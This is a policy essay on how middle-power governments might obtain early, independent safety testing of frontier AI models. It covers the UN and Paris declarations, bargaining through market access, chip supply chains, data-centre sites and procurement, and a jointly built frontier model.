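The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability levels.

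None of this would give a signatory's own testers the right to examine a model. The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing but did not propose a law to enforce it, so a developer could hire a private evaluator such as METR and say it had complied. They did ask for testing at the right time, before deployment. An international institution with verification powers might also one day test models for countries that cannot get access on their own.

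The United States rejected that idea almost at once. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two main host states were willing to make agreements with each other.

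The developers were friendlier. Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Neither statement committed a company to giving a model to any particular government.

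A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November, and this time developers signed too. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Canada, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the US Treasury secretary took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

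In Paris, the developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic's existing practice is to give early access to the American institute and usually to the British one, so it can keep this promise without giving access to anyone else. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

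A determined government could still use the text as leverage. The signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If Canada made early testing one of its standards, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to explain why their promise did not cover it. They would probably cite the wording on existing arrangements, which Canada also signed.

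### One test for many countries

The call would have more force if the signatories jointly threatened to close their markets to developers that refused. In the earlier example, the developer would leave a market worth $10 million a year rather than grant a test costing $15 million. Ten such markets are worth $100 million a year, so leaving them all would cost the developer far more than granting one test.

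This works only if the ten countries accept a shared test. If each insisted on its own, the total cost would be $150 million, and the developer would leave all ten markets. A shared test keeps the cost close to $15 million but adds some risk of leaks because more governments see the results.

The developer could also refuse the test and stay in the market. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the group will bar Heron for a year, refusing costs it $20 million on average, so it grants the test. Each country that leaves the group lowers the expected loss by $2 million. Once three have left, the expected loss is $14 million, which is low enough for the developer to refuse the other seven.

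Instead of giving those three countries tests of their own, Heron's developer could offer each country's cybersecurity agency early use of the model. This would cost perhaps $1 million per country, or $3 million in total, and avoid a $15 million test. Any one country may prefer a useful model now to a joint test that may never happen. Each government also knows that the others are receiving similar offers, and those that hold out longest may get nothing.

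The European Union avoids this problem among its members because the Commission holds the power to demand access, and no single member can trade it away. Other countries could sign a similar treaty, but that would take years and require them to trust a common evaluator. A quicker option might be to ask developers to let AISI share its findings with the group before launch. AISI often has the models already, so the main added drawback would be the risk of leaks. Officials in Canada or Singapore would learn of a dangerous ability in time to warn their banks and hospitals, though they would not run their own tests.

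Norway has already taken a small step of this kind on its own. Three days after the Paris meeting, it agreed with Britain to share good practice in testing and exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two countries also agreed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and recognised their strengths in clean energy. The statement is not binding and does not promise Norway access to any models. Signing it does not mean Norway has abandoned the September call, but a country that learns from AISI privately has less need for an international institution.

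### Chips, power and data-centre sites

Frontier developers depend on a few foreign companies, even if they sell little in those companies' home countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker and makes Nvidia's chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes both companies as sources of strategic value to their countries. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, though the American company Micron makes it too.

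In theory, ASML's exports give the Netherlands a lot of leverage. Stopping them could eventually slow the growth of the whole American AI industry, a far greater loss than any fine under the AI Act. But chip factories would keep the machines they already have, so the effect would be slow, especially if ASML kept servicing them. It would also hurt TSMC and Nvidia long before it hurt Anthropic, and the Dutch government would wreck the sales of its own most valuable technology company.

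The United States could also retaliate. In a June interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, said it might respond to a rival frontier model by imposing tariffs on unrelated goods, or by reducing intelligence cooperation and support over Ukraine. The United States could use the same measures in a dispute over chipmaking machines. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* calls Dutch export controls on ASML a possible "desperation move".

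No sensible government would take the risks of using its control over chipmaking as leverage just to get three weeks with an unreleased model, and developers know this. The threat would be more believable if the United States cut off an ally's hospitals and banks from frontier models altogether. Control over chipmaking may therefore help a country keep using frontier models but do little to get it early access for testing.

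A government can instead offer something that developers want. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that delaying a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States by a year would cost more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. It also finds that investors care more about getting power quickly than about energy prices or tax breaks. If the loss is proportional to the delay, a country that connected such a site three months sooner than its rivals could save the owner about $125 million. In return, the country could ask for a test of Heron, which would cost far less, at $15 million.

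Chatham House recommends a similar exchange, in which countries with specialised industries offer them to frontier companies in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It warns that foreign buyers can acquire the companies that give a country this leverage, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014. It therefore advises governments to give themselves the power to block such sales.

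The UAE is the clearest example of a country that has made such a trade. It had money to buy chips and energy to run them, and Leicht credits it with getting the United States to change its rules on chip exports. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and according to Chatham House, it gained access to advanced models as part of its alignment with the United States. This access was for using models, and neither account describes the UAE testing one before its release. The UAE still signed the September call for independent evaluation, perhaps because its own deal does not provide it, though signing also required very little of it.

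No government is known to have traded chipmaking equipment or memory chips for model access of either kind. Data-centre sites look more promising, but many countries can offer land and power, and a developer can choose one that does not ask for a test. The data centre may also belong to a cloud company that has no say over when Heron's developer shares the model. Hosting a data centre would not by itself bring the model into the country early, because servers that answer customers' questions don't need its weights until customers can use it.

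### Bargaining as a customer and an ally

Leicht would prefer that allies, at least in the near term, join the American supply chain and import American models. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that ordinary subscriptions are too risky for something so important. He proposes long-term agreements between governments and developers that would supply models to the state and guarantee terms for private companies. These agreements would protect against three dangers of increasing severity.

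The mildest risk is that the developer raises its prices or sells a weaker version, as any software supplier might. Leicht's remedy is to avoid depending on one supplier, for example by building software that works with several models. A more serious risk is that computing power runs short and developers keep it for their own research or for American customers. Countries can't stockpile answers from an AI model as they can oil, so he suggests buying from data centres in several places. The most severe risk is a complete cut-off. He recommends preparing for it with secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive work and a weaker fallback model from a trusted ally, such as one from France's Mistral.

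Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That strategy would make them more valuable customers but would also make any threat to exclude a developer less believable.

A developer cannot promise access that its own government may forbid. A contract with Anthropic, for example, would not have overridden the June export order. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on middle powers, objects that access to American models is not guaranteed, and cites Leicht's own argument that structural forces push against broad access. Leicht accepts that no importer can entirely remove the risk of a cut-off. He expects cut-offs to be rare because they would do lasting damage to America's credibility and its companies' business, and he thinks a fallback model would make one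 survivable.

His framework is about supply, but a government could add testing to the same contract. It might agree to buy Heron for its tax and health services only if its safety institute could test a version without safeguards for 20 working days before launch. This would need no new law, and a developer that wanted the contract could include the cost of the test in its price. But most procurement officials would settle for testing the model before they start using it, which could be months after launch. The government would have to insist on the earlier date, even though the contract would benefit it as a customer without that clause.

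Chatham House sets out four broader strategies and the drawbacks of each. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has, but it has to guess which parts will matter in ten years. It can align with one superpower, as the UAE has, but the superpower's priorities may change. It can share resources with other countries, as EU members do, if they trust one another enough to keep to a common position. Or it can hedge by combining suppliers, as Japan does with American cloud services and its own Japanese-language models, but this takes a lot of technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious.

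Allies also have something to offer the American government itself, since it wants their help against China. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht points out that countries that fail to secure AI infrastructure from the United States may later take it from China on worse terms, and that this would be a serious problem for Washington. Some advocates of middle powers would use this as a threat. They say that if the United States refuses these countries its models and China does not, the countries should stop supplying chips to American companies and be willing to change sides.

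Japan or Poland would find it hard to carry out a threat to change sides, because they rely on the United States for their defence. Changing sides would also leave them dependent on another host state that is no more obliged to share unreleased models. Governments that mainly want to test models would do better to ask the United States to promise that their institutes may start testing alongside CAISI, or a few days later. The United States would give up much less by promising this than by promising unlimited supply, and American officials did relent over AISI in October. However, AISI could point to years of useful work, and a new institute would have to offer something comparable, such as tests in its own language.

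### A shared frontier model

If the United States can always cut off its allies, they could build a model that it does not control. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht calls the wish to build one's own systems the core mistake in middle-power strategy, but he takes the idea more seriously in *The Moonshot*. There he argues that if the best models are as important as they seem and the United States is as unpredictable as it seems, a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier, and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre".

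He told Reed that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years, which he called an educated guess. The estimate assumes that Europe, Canada, the UK, Australia, Japan and South Korea pool their money, talent and influence over supply chains. They would also need about 3 million chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, more than anyone could buy at the time, and would use American coding agents at least at the start. Leicht expects each six months of delay to add around $100 billion. By that reckoning, the cost had reached about $600 billion by December.

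The sum, $125 billion a year, is large but not impossible. It is less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to spend on capital projects in 2026. The case for sharing the cost is that no mid-sized economy could pay it alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and urges other countries to act together before the gap becomes permanent.

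Leicht doubts the project will happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative effort with no clear way of earning the money back. Washington could block the chips and coding agents the project needs, and after restricting Fable because of its cyber abilities, it would have little reason to help others build an equivalent that it could not control. Nvidia would like more customers, but it needs the US government's permission to export. The partners would therefore need considerable leverage over the United States before they could start a project meant to end their dependence on it.

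The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admires the essay but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing, since it sets a standard that no government is likely to meet. The objection is even stronger for governments whose main aim is testing, because a year's share of the $500 billion would pay for more than a thousand institutes with AISI's annual budget. At the UN in September, Emmanuel Macron said that countries "must build the capacity to audit these models", and they can start without a frontier model of their own.

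A shared model would give its owners very deep access to at least one frontier system. Their testers could work with its weights from the first day of training. The partners would need to guarantee that access in the founding treaty, because otherwise the country hosting the data centre and staff would have the same power over the others that the United States has now. None of them would gain any right to test the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI. But if their own model were nearly as good, they would have much less to lose by threatening to exclude an American one.
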